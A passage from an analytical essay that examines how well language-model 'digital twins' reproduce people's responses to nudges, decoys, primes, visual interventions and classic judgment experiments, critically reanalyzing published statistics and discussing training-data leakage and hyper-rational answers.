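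The same calculation for organ donation gives $z \approx 6$. The default's estimated effect on people was 4 points with a standard error of 4, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of 10 points, but it could not plausibly have missed the 34-point effect that the twins showed.

An agency that could change only one of these forms would have picked the wrong one if it had relied on twins. Averaging the two effects would have hidden this error, since the average is about 20 points for twins and 15 for people, which looks like a fairly good match.

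Individual accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Twins predicted 69 percent of the energy choices correctly but mostly missed the effect there. They predicted 58 percent of the donation choices correctly, no better than guessing that everyone is a donor, which would have been right 59 percent of the time.

### Decoys

Adding an option that few people want can change how people choose between the others. Suppose a shop sells a cheap, basic printer and a better, more expensive one. If it adds a third printer that costs as much as the better one but prints more slowly, more customers may buy the better one because it looks like a good deal by comparison. This is the attraction effect. In the compromise effect, the shop instead adds a printer that is even better and more expensive, and more customers may buy the second printer because it is now the middle option.

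Peng and colleagues tested both effects with 501 people and their twins, using newly written descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans. Each participant made one choice between two options and two choices among three, one with each kind of decoy. The researchers measured how often participants chose the target, the option the decoy should help.

The attraction decoy made people more likely to choose the target, with a coefficient of 0.18 ($p = .01$). Among twins the coefficient was −0.24 ($p = .10$), and the difference between the two is larger than chance would easily explain ($z \approx 2.7$). The compromise decoy had no clear effect on people (0.06), but it made twins significantly less likely to choose the target (−0.54).

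The twins' odds of choosing the target were also about 17 times as high as people's. This left the decoys little room to increase the target's share, but it doesn't explain why they reduced it. The twins may have judged each product on its own merits, in which case a third option would take some choices from the other two. People may do this too, but the decoy also makes the target more attractive to them.

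The compromise effect did appear in people who spent longer on their choices, and became significant among those whose response time, used as the measure of attention, was more than about 0.6 standard deviations above average. The researchers assigned each twin its person's response time in the analysis, and it made no difference to the twins' choices. A twin answers the same way whether its person would study the printers or click through, unless something in the person's record reveals which.

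Peng and colleagues also report that twins predicted people's choices better than random guessing in the three-option trials, with 59 percent correct for the attraction decoy against a benchmark of 33 percent. That benchmark is too low because hardly anyone should choose an attraction decoy, so a guesser who ignored it would be right about half the time. In the two-option trials, where the benchmark is 50 percent, twins got 58 percent right.

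### Writing about gratitude and lack of control

Psychologists often prime people, or put them in a particular state of mind, by having them write about an experience. In the mega-study, 1,000 people and their twins each wrote a response to one of four prompts. One group recalled feeling sincerely grateful for someone's help, and its comparison group described their morning routine. Another group recalled an incident they couldn't control, and its comparison group recalled one they could. They all then rated how they felt and answered other questions that the prime might affect. The table gives the average rating in the comparison and primed groups on a scale from 1 to 7.

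| Prime | Outcome | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Feeling grateful | 5.19 → 6.00 (+0.81) | 4.34 → 5.67 (+1.33) |
| Gratitude | Further questions | 4.82 → 5.21 (+0.39) | 4.39 → 4.90 (+0.51) |
| Lack of control | Feeling a lack of control | 2.81 → 3.12 (+0.31) | 2.79 → 3.79 (+1.00) |
| Lack of control | Further questions | 3.83 → 4.05 (+0.22) | 3.92 → 4.38 (+0.46) |

(For people's answers to the further questions, the supplement gives effects of 0.81 and 0.32. These are the coefficients for the first outcome, apparently copied by mistake. The averages, and the tests of the difference between people and twins, agree on 0.39 and 0.22.)

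Both primes changed twins' reported feelings more than people's, and the effect of the lack-of-control prime was three times as large in twins. A person's mood still depends on the rest of their day after they spend two minutes writing about a kind neighbor. A twin's prompt contains nothing about the respondent's day, so the paragraph the twin has just written is the only information it has about how the respondent feels at the moment.

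The further questions asked after the lack-of-control prime are more informative when taken separately. Some measured fatigue, with items such as "I had a hard time thinking about the event," and others measured a general liking for predictability. Peng and colleagues write that fatigue rose more in people than in twins, but their averages imply the reverse, with a rise of about 0.9 points in twins and 0.2 in people. Liking for predictability rose by about 0.26 points in people and 0.05 in twins.

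So the prime strongly affected what twins reported about the event, but not their general preferences. Their records already contain hundreds of answers about personality, and the model is instructed to stay consistent with them. This is a drawback for priming research, which largely tests whether a passing state of mind affects judgments about something else. The gratitude prime did not follow this pattern. It raised twins' concern for people hurt by tariffs by 0.24 points, though this could be chance, and did not change human respondents' concern.

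### Proof of ownership for a luxury sweater

A luxury product loses some of its appeal when everyone seems to have one. Luxury firms have begun to attach "digital passports", permanent online records of who owns each item, to their products. In the mega-study, 600 people chose a luxury sweater and imagined wearing it on a night out and seeing many other people in the same one. Half read that their sweater came with a public digital record proving that they owned it. The participants' digital twins did the same, choosing from written descriptions of the sweaters.

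The passport raised people's typical guess of the sweater's price by about 28 percent, from $150 to $190. Twins guessed about $345 without the passport and $360 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The real sweaters cost $532 on average, so the twins' guesses were closer to the true price, but they missed the effect the experiment was testing.

People also rated the sweater's status higher with the passport, by 0.14 points out of 7, but the difference is not statistically significant. Twins rated it about 0.4 points lower, a significant drop. Peng and colleagues suggest that the certificate gives human owners a reassurance of authenticity that a model can't fully reproduce. This would explain why the passport didn't affect twins' price guesses, but not why their status ratings fell.

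### Instructions to imagine or reconsider

Peng and colleagues compared 1,001 people with their twins and found that, if anything, the twins followed survey instructions less earnestly than the people did. One might have expected the opposite, because companies train language models to follow instructions.

In the first task, participants rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote one argument for the other side and rated their support again. People moved an average of 6.2 points toward the other side, and twins moved 2.8. Two features of the study weaken this comparison. The survey told people which side to argue for, but the twins' version couldn't adapt to earlier answers, so it asked only for a position different from their own. The study also had no control group that rated the statement twice without writing anything. People's answers vary between ratings,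 and the researchers counted any change by someone who started out neutral as movement toward the other side. Some of the 6.2 points may therefore be random variation, which would inflate the figure for people much more than the one for twins, whose changes varied far less.

The second task did have control groups. Participants imagined three situations, in either a plain or a more stressful version, and answered two questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7. Imagining a teammate who had missed a deadline changed people's average response by 0.48 points and twins' by 0.14. Imagining a difficult puzzle to be solved against the clock, with others watching, changed people's by 1.22 points and twins' by 0.63. In the third situation, participants imagined lying in bed with either a headache or a sharp pain in the foot, and rated how serious it was and whether they would seek help. The average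 response differed between the two versions by only 0.12 points for people, but by 0.57 for twins. All three differences between people and twins were statistically significant.

The third task was deliberately absurd. Participants imagined, for example, being an echo that occurs before the sound it repeats, or one that occurs during it, and rated how content they were with their existence. The questions had no right answer. The researchers wanted to see whether the two versions of a scenario would affect twins' ratings more than people's, and found that they didn't. In a scenario about being a mirror, people's ratings differed by 0.88 points between the versions and twins' ratings by 0.56. In the other two scenarios, the effects for people and twins were small and about equal in size, but went in opposite directions.

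### Algorithms that screen job applicants

The hiring experiment used a within-subject design in which 999 people and their twins each read four job postings and rated them on eight statements from 1 to 7. Two of the postings, chosen at random, said an algorithm would screen applicants, and the other two said the hiring team would. The table gives the change in the average rating when an algorithm does the screening.

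| Statement | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| I would apply | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| I would be hired | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| The process will be timely | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| The process will make the job's expectations clear | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Communication will be clear and transparent | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| The hiring policies are fair | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| The process will identify the best applicants | −0.33 | −0.04 |
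| The firm encourages social interaction | −0.59 | −0.09 |

The difference between people and twins is statistically significant for the last five statements but not for the first three. Peng and colleagues take the first three as evidence that experiments on twins "can uncover unbiased treatment effects" even where twins are wrong about the levels. For example, twins rated their chances of being hired about 0.7 points higher than people did, but the algorithm lowered both ratings by a similar amount.

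I don't think the table supports this. Twins hardly reacted to the algorithm on any of the eight statements, and they match people only on the three where people hardly reacted either. Twins that ignored the hiring policy altogether would have matched people on the same three. We can't tell from this experiment whether the twins captured people's weak reactions or ignored the policy, because the margins of error on the first three statements are about as large as the effects on people. A firm that used twins to find out what applicants think of its screening software would conclude that applicants barely mind, when in fact they think noticeably less of the firm.

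### Advertising to women

The closest match in this group of experiments was on the fairness of targeted advertising. Participants read about a snack company whose new product suited its female customers better. The company then advertised either to everyone or directly to women, and participants rated the plan's fairness from 1 to 9. Among the 357 people, targeting lowered the rating from 7.47 to 6.38, a drop of 1.09 points. Among their twins, it fell from 7.30 to 6.50, a drop of 0.80. (The supplement prints the twins' two averages the other way round, but its own description and statistical tests fit only this order.)

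The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance ($p = .21$), although the data are also compatible with an effect on twins only a third as large as the effect on people. The result is still useful because the twins' ratings dropped, as people's did, by a similar amount, and their overall average rating was almost the same as people's.

The twins' average effect was about right, but their answers varied too little. Of the nine possible ratings, 63 percent of twins chose 7, compared with 20 percent of people. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation and use the result to decide how many participants to recruit. On that measure, targeting had an effect of about 0.54 in people and 1.0 in twins. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, a researcher who relied on the twins would recruit about 16 people per group when she needed about 54. Planning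 sample sizes is one of the uses that Horton and colleagues suggested for simulated participants.

### The direction of the error

The table gives the effects for the two defaults in percentage points, those for the decoys in log-odds (the full gap, which is twice the coefficient), and the rest on the scales described above.

| Intervention | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Twins compared with people |
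|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out default, organ donation | +4 | +34 | Overreacted |
| Opt-out default, green energy | +25 | +7 at most | Underreacted |
| Attraction decoy | +0.36 | −0.48 | Opposite direction |
| Compromise decoy | +0.12 | −1.08 | Opposite direction |
| Gratitude prime, feeling grateful | +0.81 | +1.33 | Overreacted |
| Lack-of-control prime, feeling it | +0.31 | +1.00 | Overreacted |
| Digital passport, guessed price | +28% | +4% | Underreacted |
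| Digital passport, status | +0.14 | −0.41 | Opposite direction |
| Arguing the other side | 6.2 | 2.8 | Underreacted |
| Imagining a late teammate | +0.48 | +0.14 | Underreacted |
| Imagining time pressure | +1.22 | +0.63 | Underreacted |
| Imagining foot pain | +0.12 | +0.57 | Overreacted |
| Hiring algorithm, five beliefs | −0.25 to −0.59 | −0.03 to −0.09 | Underreacted |
| Hiring algorithm, three beliefs | −0.07 to −0.11 | −0.04 to −0.07 | No clear difference |
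| Targeted advertising | −1.09 | −0.80 | No clear difference |

No single correction factor would make the twins' effects match people's. Dividing by 1.6 would correct the twins' gratitude prime effect, but it would reduce their green energy effect to about 4 points, compared with 25 for people. A positive factor also can't correct an effect with the wrong sign.

A rule based on the type of intervention would be nearly as useful. Twins might overreact when the text names a feeling and the next question asks about it, and underreact when the effect depends on an experience that the text doesn't convey, such as what it is like to have a machine reject a job application. This fits the primes, the passport's effect on price and the hiring experiment. It doesn't fit the imagined situations, because the puzzle described time pressure and an audience and then asked how anxious participants felt,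 and twins underreacted. It also doesn't explain why the errors went in opposite directions for the two defaults, which are the same intervention applied to different choices. Peng and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the organ donation question is much more famous.

The accuracy nudge would add another overreaction to the list, but nothing in its design would have told a researcher so in advance.

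### The same defaults on a newer model

The mega-study ran its twins on GPT-4.1. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* reran both default experiments on GPT-5.4, predicting each participant's choice under both forms.

The paper's "digital twin" estimates of the default effect are −0.28 for organ donation and −0.20 for green energy, or minus 28 and minus 20 percentage points. These are not the effects on the twins themselves. For a person who saw the opt-out form, the method takes the person's real answer and subtracts the model's prediction for the opt-in form. For a person who saw the opt-in form, it subtracts the real answer from the model's prediction for the opt-out form. Each estimate is therefore a mixture of human answers and predictions. When the two groups are about equal in size, as they were here, it comes to approximately

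$$\hat\tau_{\text{mixed}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat\tau_{\text{people}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat\tau_{\text{twin}},$$

because random assignment makes the average predictions in the two groups nearly the same. The paper doesn't report $\hat\tau_{\text{twin}}$, but rearranging gives $2\hat\tau_{\text{mixed}} - \hat\tau_{\text{people}}$:

| | People | Mixed estimate | Implied effect on twins |
|---|---|---|---|
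| Organ donation | +0.04 | −0.28 | −0.60 |
| Green energy | +0.25 | −0.20 | −0.64 |

Taken at face value, telling GPT-5.4's twins that they were already donors made them 60 points less likely to be donors, which would be surprising. GPT-4.1's twins moved 34 points in the other direction on the same question, and the paper doesn't comment on the sign.

The labels of the two forms may have been swapped when the predictions were stored. This would flip the sign of the effect but leave the correlations between predictions and people's choices within each form positive, and the twins' real effects would then be about +60 and +64 points. A mix-up over which answer counted as "donor" on one form would instead make that form's predictions run opposite to people's choices. That doesn't seem to have happened, at least for green energy, where the average correlation within each form was 0.37. I can't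 tell from the published figures whether the labels were swapped, but someone with the code could check quickly.

If the signs are correct, the twins moved in the wrong direction on both questions. If the labels were swapped, they overreacted to both defaults, including the green energy one, to which GPT-4.1's twins had underreacted. Besides using a different model, the rerun asked each question separately and used probabilities instead of single answers. A correction based on the twins' errors in the original setup would not have worked in the rerun.

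### Nudging a model and nudging a twin

Some studies test how nudges affect a language model's own choices rather than those of simulated people. This matters for software agents that shop, book or allocate money on someone's behalf, since they work through interfaces full of pre-filled values.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models on two games, each played once. In the extraction game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. In the contribution game, four players each put in between 0 and 30 tokens, and they lose what they put in unless the total reaches 60. The prompt described the model only as a participant in a behavioral experiment. It then prefilled a number for the model and added one of four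 sentences about that number.

The researchers measured how much more probability the model gave to a number when it was pre-filled than when it wasn't. A value of 0 means that the default did nothing, and 1 means that it moved all of the model's probability onto that number. These are the averages across models and pre-filled numbers:

| What the sentence conveyed | Extraction game | Contribution game |
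|---|---|---|
| The number is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The number is pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The number is shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the number; choose what you prefer | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose, but the third weakened the default in both games. Individual models shifted much more than the averages did. With 18 tokens pre-filled in the extraction game, Llama 3.3 gave that number a probability of 0.99 after the first sentence and 0.00 after the third. With 26 pre-filled, a number that no sensible strategy recommends, the probability GPT-5.4 gave it rose from 0.27 after the first sentence to 0.88 after the second. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that following defaults is not a stable trait of a model. They also cite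 work by Manuel Cherep and others that found that AI agents respond to nudges much more strongly than people do.

None of this shows whether a digital twin is accurate, meaning that it does what its person would do. If Ruth, the imagined retired nurse, would untick the box, her twin should untick it too, however strongly the base model tends to follow defaults. When a model chooses for itself, there is no correct amount of default-following to compare it with, except perhaps what its user would want.

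In practice the two are hard to separate, because the twin's answer comes from the same model. Any effect of a form's wording on the model can carry over into the twins' answers, where it becomes part of the condition error in Perkowski's equation. Researchers could estimate the size of this part by giving the model both donor forms with an empty profile. If the opt-out form still raises donation by 30 points, then most of the twins' 34 points probably has little to do with the people they copy.

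Rewording the form is another check that takes little effort. People also respond differently to differently worded defaults, so some variation is expected, but it seems very unlikely that a sentence like the third one would take a group of people from nearly all keeping a number to none keeping it. If a twin experiment gives very different effects for two forms that people would read as equivalent, neither result is very reliable.

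The games also bear on the sign of the effect in the GPT-5.4 rerun. With the first sentence, GPT-5.4 moved toward the pre-filled number in the extraction game (by 0.63 on average) and barely moved in the contribution game (0.04). Because it did not, on average, move away from the default in either game, a real 60-point move away from the donor default is somewhat less likely than swapped labels, though playing a character might change how a model reacts.

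### What experts expected

Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how the twins would perform, to gauge how well the experts understood the technology. The experts generally failed to predict the twins' behavior. This suggests that researchers can't rely on experience to identify the interventions twins would get wrong and use twins only for the others.

Expert judgment is therefore not a reliable guide to when to trust a twin. Expert forecasts could still serve as a benchmark, which evaluations of twins rarely include. An agency that can't afford an experiment on its donor form could ask a few dozen people who have run similar experiments to predict how donors would respond. Twins would be worth using instead only if they predicted the human result better than that group.

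## When the intervention includes pictures

Many nudges are visual, such as a traffic-light label on a food package, a photograph on a cigarette packet, or a web page with one large button and one small link. Premise 3 requires twins and people to receive the same intervention, but the mega-study's twins received no pictures. Peng and colleagues write that digital twins "cannot process visual images."

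The mega-study's program sent GPT-4.1, the model on which the twins ran, only the text of each survey. The model also accepts images, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page, and OpenAI's developer guide describes image analysis as a normal ability of recent language models. The leading models from Anthropic and Google can also analyze images. A researcher could have attached photographs to the mega-study's prompts in 2025.

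### Removing the pictures or describing them

In the accuracy nudge experiment, Peng and colleagues removed the pictures for both people and twins. The headlines that participants rated for accuracy or funniness came from the original study, which had shown them with images. Removing the images keeps the comparison fair, but it changes the human experiment. On social media, a story about a singing spider usually comes with a picture of the spider, which may be much of the reason people share it. The finding that the nudges did not improve people's discernment therefore comes from headlines without pictures.

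In a study of home interiors, two hundred people and their twins made four choices between a minimalist option and a fuller one. For two of the choices, people saw photographs and twins read AI-written descriptions. For the other two, both read the same text. They rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 means no preference and higher numbers favor the minimalist option. The study tested whether a 12-question scale of how much someone likes owning few things predicts which rooms they prefer.

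| Choice | What people got | Correlation with the scale, people | Correlation with the scale, twins | Average preference, people | Average preference, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | Photographs | 0.56 | 0.60 | 4.53 | 5.11 |
| Wardrobe | Photographs | 0.44 | 0.65 | 4.89 | 5.68 |
| Bedroom | Text | 0.46 | 0.57 | 4.36 | 5.49 |
| Home office | Text | 0.44 | 0.64 | 4.30 | 5.23 |

The scale predicted preferences in both groups for all four choices. Twins liked the minimalist options more than people did, but the gap was no larger where people had seen photographs. Peng and colleagues also found no significant difference between pictures and text in how the scale predicted preferences ($p = .249$).

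This is weaker support for descriptions than it looks. The photographs always showed an apartment and a wardrobe, and the text always described a bedroom and an office, so the effect of the format can't be separated from the effect of the rooms. The regression also pooled people and twins, so it did not test whether their responses diverged when only one group saw pictures. The estimate was imprecise too. The published figures imply that a difference of one standard deviation on the scale moved preferences by about 0.26 points less for pictures than for text, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.7 less to 0.2 more. Giving some of the people the twins' descriptions would have been a much better test.

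The task was also easy for the twins because their profiles included their person's earlier answers to the same minimalism scale, and they were told to stay consistent with them. Since nobody was randomly assigned to an intervention, the study can't show whether a visual nudge would work on twins.

The luxury sweater study also showed people photographs and gave their twins text descriptions. One describes an olive men's button-up with a high neck, five brown buttons and no pockets. Each participant picked one of six sweaters before reading about the digital passport. Agreement between people's choices and their twins' was weak, with a kappa of 0.166 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

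Three of the sweaters were for women and three for men, and even this small amount of agreement seems to come mostly from twins choosing from the same group as their person, which they did about 86 percent of the time. Picking at random within that group would have given a kappa of about 0.14, assuming that choices were spread evenly within each group. The descriptions therefore did little to help the twins match anyone's taste. The photographs might not have helped either, because the record contains few clues to taste in clothes, and people might not choose the same sweater twice.

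Replacing the photographs with descriptions probably harmed the estimated effect of the passport less than the predictions of which sweater people chose. The photographs were the same with and without the passport, so whatever the descriptions left out affected both conditions. In Perkowski's terms, the condition errors can still be equal, in which case they cancel. They are unlikely to cancel when the picture itself is the intervention.

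### What a description changes

Whoever writes a description chooses what to include. The twins' text about the apartments mentions two armchairs, a CD collection and a traffic sign, but it can't list everything, and it doesn't convey whether the room feels cosy or cramped.

A description also spells out details that a viewer might never think about. The twins read that one wardrobe holds about 20 garments and the other more than 70, but few people looking at the photographs would count. Because the text states the difference the researchers were interested in, the twins might react more strongly than people in an experiment on a nudge.

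Describing an image in words removes its salience, meaning how strongly something draws the eye. Suppose a website shows a large green "Accept" button and a small gray "Decline" link. The design works because many visitors barely notice the link. A description gives the button and the link about half a sentence each, and the twin reads both. The description also states that one is large and the other small, which might lead the twin to express suspicion of the site. Its response could be stronger or weaker than a visitor's because it is responding to an account of the design, while the visitor is responding to what stands out on the page.

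Models make different choices when they see pictures than when they read text. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba choose products from photographs of packages and from a written list of the same products. After correction for noise, the two sets of preferences correlated at only 0.56 to 0.60. This correlation doesn't show which set is closer to people's preferences, but a researcher who replaces pictures with text should expect the same model to choose differently.

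### Showing simulated respondents the pictures

Tests of models that receive the pictures have had mixed results. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, Tsai and Lai (2026) reran six published experiments on logos and color with simulated consumers described only by age, gender and location. In one of the original experiments, people expected a product to be more comfortable when the brand's logo was round rather than angular. Each simulated consumer saw the image, gave a rating, explained it, and then answered a question checking whether it had noticed the relevant feature.

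The models identified the features every time, but GPT-4o-mini reproduced only one of the six effects and GPT-5.4-mini two. GPT-4o-mini also reversed the logo effect, rating sofas with an angular logo as more comfortable than those with a round one (6.83 against 6.51, $p = .012$). It associated the angular logo with better support. GPT-5.4-mini got the direction of the logo effect right.

Tsai and Lai counted an effect as reproduced if it was significant and in the right direction, which is a rough standard. They compared the models with published results, some from small samples, instead of rerunning the experiments on people, so some of the effects the models failed to reproduce might not be real. Both models are small and cheap, and larger ones might do better. Telling the models about the original theory or its statistics moved their average ratings toward the human result, but the ratings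 still varied less than half as much as people's. A researcher testing a new logo would also have no human result to give the models.

Models are better at predicting the emotions that a picture arouses in an average viewer. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak et al., 2026) compared model ratings with human ratings on three collections of emotional images. The correlations were above 0.84 for how pleasant or unpleasant an image is, but only 0.44 to 0.52 for arousal, or how stirring it is, and the models tended to overestimate how strongly people respond. This is a problem for testing something like a graphic health warning, which is meant to be stirring. Telling the model a rater's age, sex, country and current mood made little difference. GPT-4.1's content filters blocked 34 of the images, although newer models accepted them all.

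Models also seem to overestimate how persuasive images are. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (2025) compares several models' judgments of images with those of human annotators. Among images on which the annotators agreed reasonably well, GPT-5 identified 97 percent of those they considered persuasive, but they agreed with only 47 percent of its "persuasive" judgments. A charity that used such a model to screen its posters would discard few good ones but keep many that don't work.

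Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, had 673 people each watch two short Instagram videos and rate how emotional, dramatic and novel they were. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni received the same videos, along with each person's demographics and score on a sensation-seeking scale. Agreement between each person and their simulated copy was 0.14 for both models, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Agreement among people was 0.29.

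Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the models used the profiles by shuffling them, so that each simulated viewer got someone else's. Gemini's agreement fell to 0.02, but Qwen's fell only to 0.12, so Qwen was mostly responding to the video rather than the person. These profiles were much thinner than the mega-study's. This research has not yet tested showing a video to a twin built from 500 answers.

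#### Shelves, signs and positions

The most encouraging result comes from a study of store displays. Kim and colleagues built simulated shoppers from the demographics and purchase records of real households and showed them images of a store. A "SPECIAL" sign raised purchases of a product by a factor of 1.40, within the range of 1.37 to 1.54 that displays had achieved at two real US retailers. The models only rated their interest in a product from 0 to 10, and a fixed rule turned the rating into a chance of purchase, so the size of the effect depends partly on that rule. Two of the three authors work at the company Intellicia.

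The same researchers found a serious problem with position, which matters because moving healthy food to a better shelf is a standard nudge. They made images of shelves with 12 products, each with a letter from A to L, and moved the products so that each one stood in every position once. They then fitted a model in which the chance of choosing product $j$ on shelf $n$ is

$$P_n(j) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_{\ell_{nj}} + \gamma_{c_{nj}} + \delta_{k_{nj}})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(\alpha_{\ell_{nj'}} + \gamma_{c_{nj'}} + \delta_{k_{nj'}})}.$$

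Here $\alpha$ is the effect of the letter, $\gamma$ the effect of the position and $\delta$ the appeal of the product itself. Rearranging the shelf lets us estimate the three separately.

The letter A alone multiplied the odds of a choice by 2.3 to 8.8, depending on the model. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top raised its log-odds by 0.66 to 1.18, roughly doubling or tripling its odds. For people choosing from photographs of shelves, the corresponding figure is 0.11, or about 12 percent more choices. A retailer that tested the move on these models would overestimate its effect by a factor of six to eleven. When the researchers turned the image upside down, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash preferred the bottom shelf, which was now at the top, so they were responding to position in the image, not to the shelf.

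Kim and colleagues can estimate $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and subtract them, which makes the models' rankings of products more reliable. But this doesn't help when the nudge is a change in position, because the subtraction removes the nudge's effect too. They propose adding back the position effect found in earlier studies of people, but the simulated experiment would then return the human result that the researchers had put into it.

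### Conditions that a twin does not experience

A person looking at a picture in an experiment may have poor eyesight or little time, and a researcher can tell the twin so. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, tested whether telling a model about poor eyesight is enough to reproduce its effects. In an earlier experiment, people had named the objects in photographs at eight levels of blur. Chen showed 14 models either the blurred photographs or the clear ones with a statement of the eyesight that would produce the same blur, such as 20/165 vision.

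Telling the models about poor eyesight changed nothing. At the strongest level, people did no better than chance, while models told about equally poor eyesight still named 84 to 98 percent of the objects. Blurring the photograph itself lowered every model's accuracy, and for seven models the drop was as large as it was for people. Models could predict much of the effect of poor eyesight on people, however. When Chen asked three leading models to estimate how many objects people would recognize, their estimates showed 80 to 98 percent of the drop in people's accuracy.

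Suppose the donor agency prints its form in larger type for older people, and Ruth's record mentions that she has cataracts. Her twin could easily read an image of either version, so the larger type would appear to make no difference. The agency would do better to blur the image, or to ask the model how many people with cataracts could read the small print. But blurring reproduces only what a researcher knows how to simulate, and the agency can't tell from a group estimate how Ruth would react.

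Time pressure and inattention are harder to put into an image. A researcher can write "you are in a hurry" in the prompt, but the model will still process every word of the form, and Chen's results give little reason to expect the sentence to make it overlook anything. Asking a model to reason more can also reduce its agreement with people. When Shrestha and colleagues had the models reason step by step about the videos, agreement fell from 0.14 to 0.07 for Gemini and stayed the same for Qwen. They suggest that people rate videos on a quick impression, while a model told to reason analyzes them.

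Differences in time don't explain every failure of the twins, though. In the mega-study's green energy experiment, the default affected people who decided quickly no more than people who took longer ($p = .88$). But the participants were paid to take the survey, which gave them a reason to read the question. Someone who fills in the same form at the end of a long queue may behave differently, and neither the participants' answers nor their twins' would show it.

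A one-off survey also leaves out the effect of repetition. Someone who gets a reminder every Monday may stop noticing it by the fifth week, but a twin sees it only once. Listing the four earlier reminders in the twin's prompt would probably draw attention to the repetition rather than make the reminder easier to ignore.

Most of the mega-study's experiments recorded whether people said they would do something, such as become an organ donor, change energy supplier or buy a printer, and not whether they did it. Even a twin that matched every answer would mispredict behavior if people didn't do what they said. One reason for caution is that when Park and colleagues ran economic games for real money, interview-based twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did.

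Kim and colleagues compared their simulated shoppers with real purchases. On average, a category in a household's simulated basket appeared in 29.1 percent of that household's later shopping trips. The figure was 28.8 percent for a basket copied from one of the household's past trips, so the simulation did about as well as a method that needs no language model. It did better at reproducing differences between groups of households. The simulated shoppers in this test received only average purchase rates by age and a description of the household. The differences they showed between groups correlated with the real ones at 0.30 and 0.25 in two samples, compared with 0.13 for a regression trained on 383 other households.

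Some companies may want to skip the survey and use personas in place of a field experiment, for example to let a program improve an advertisement over many rounds. Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing people with personas is equivalent to changing the population on which the program tests its advertisements, as if the company had moved its test from New York to Jakarta, provided that the program sees only the overall score and the score depends only on the advertisement, not on how the program produced it. The proof doesn't require personas to like the same advertisements as people do, so the advertisement that works best on personas may not work best on people.

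## Interventions the model has read about and interventions it has not

Suppose the donor agency has compared twins with people on ten forms and the effects agreed every time. Premise 4 is that the agency can now rely on the twins for an eleventh form that nobody has seen. Whether it can depends on why the twins agreed with people on the first ten. The twins may predict the eleventh effect too if the model inferred how people would respond, but the earlier agreement offers no such assurance if the model's training data included the results of those ten experiments.

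### Two explanations with opposite predictions

Leakage happens when a model reproduces a result because the study, or text about it, was in its training data. Journal articles, textbooks and lecture notes describe famous psychology experiments thousands of times. A model given the text of one of these experiments can return the answer participants are known to give, even if it could not predict anyone's response to an unfamiliar text.

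Testing a model on experiments it has read about can overstate its accuracy on new ones. Suppose a model predicts the direction of an effect correctly 60 percent of the time when it can't recall the result, and it recalls the published results of 70 percent of famous experiments. It will be right on 88 percent of famous experiments ($0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$) and 60 percent of new ones. An agency that had tested it only on famous experiments would expect 12 mistakes in 100 predictions about new experiments and get 40.

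A model might recognize a specific text, such as the organ donation question that Peng and colleagues copied word for word from a classic study. Or it might have learned a general finding, such as that people like a middle option, and apply it to products it has never seen described. Recognizing a text doesn't help the model with a new form. It can still apply a general finding there, as a human expert would, and this works as far as the finding holds.

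Peng and colleagues suspect that leakage explains why their twins responded unevenly to the two defaults. This is only suggestive evidence, because the donation and energy questions also differ in topic and wording.

The other explanation is hyper-rationality, the tendency of twins to be better informed and more logical than the people they copy. Twins in the mega-study knew facts that people got wrong, and were more likely than people to say they chose what to watch online in order to influence what a platform would recommend next.

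Richer records did not reduce this tendency in the economic games that Park and colleagues ran, and neither did fine-tuning an open-weight model on other participants' choices. The fine-tuned twins contributed too much instead of acting selfishly, and nearly all of them gave the same answer.

The two explanations lead to opposite predictions when a famous experiment has demonstrated a bias, because a twin that repeats the published result will show the bias and a hyper-rational twin won't.

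### Sixteen classic experiments on one panel

The Twin-2K-500 panel completed tasks from 16 published experiments on judgment and choice, and Toubia and colleagues gave the same tasks to twins running on GPT-4.1 mini. The human panel reproduced nearly all of the published effects, both the first time and when they repeated the tasks, while the twins reproduced about half. The table gives eleven of the comparisons.

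| Experiment | What people in the panel did | What their twins did |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Took more risks when the outcomes were described as losses | The same |
| Linda problem | Rated "feminist bank teller" as likelier than "bank teller" | The same |
| Relative savings | Were likelier to drive to another store when the discount was a larger share of the price | The same |
| Anchoring, tallest redwood | Gave estimates that drifted toward a number they had just seen | The same |
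| Anchoring, African countries in the UN | Gave estimates that drifted toward the number | 98.8 percent answered 54, which is correct |
| Outcome bias | Judged a doctor's decision more favorably when the operation succeeded | Approved of the decision either way |
| Sunk cost | Planned more purchases when they had already spent money | The opposite |
| Allais problem | Changed their preference between two forms of a lottery | All chose the safer option on both forms |
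| Omission bias | 45 percent refused a risky vaccine that lowered their overall risk | 4 percent refused it |
| Probability matching | About 30 percent chose the best guessing strategy | All chose it |
| Base rates | Used them, contrary to the classic finding | The same |

Leakage can't explain the misses. Sunk cost, outcome bias and the Allais problem are standard textbook material, so a model repeating the textbook results would have shown all three effects. Toubia and colleagues did replace the video rental stores in the sunk cost question with coffee shops, which might stop a model from recognizing the text but would hardly reverse the effect.

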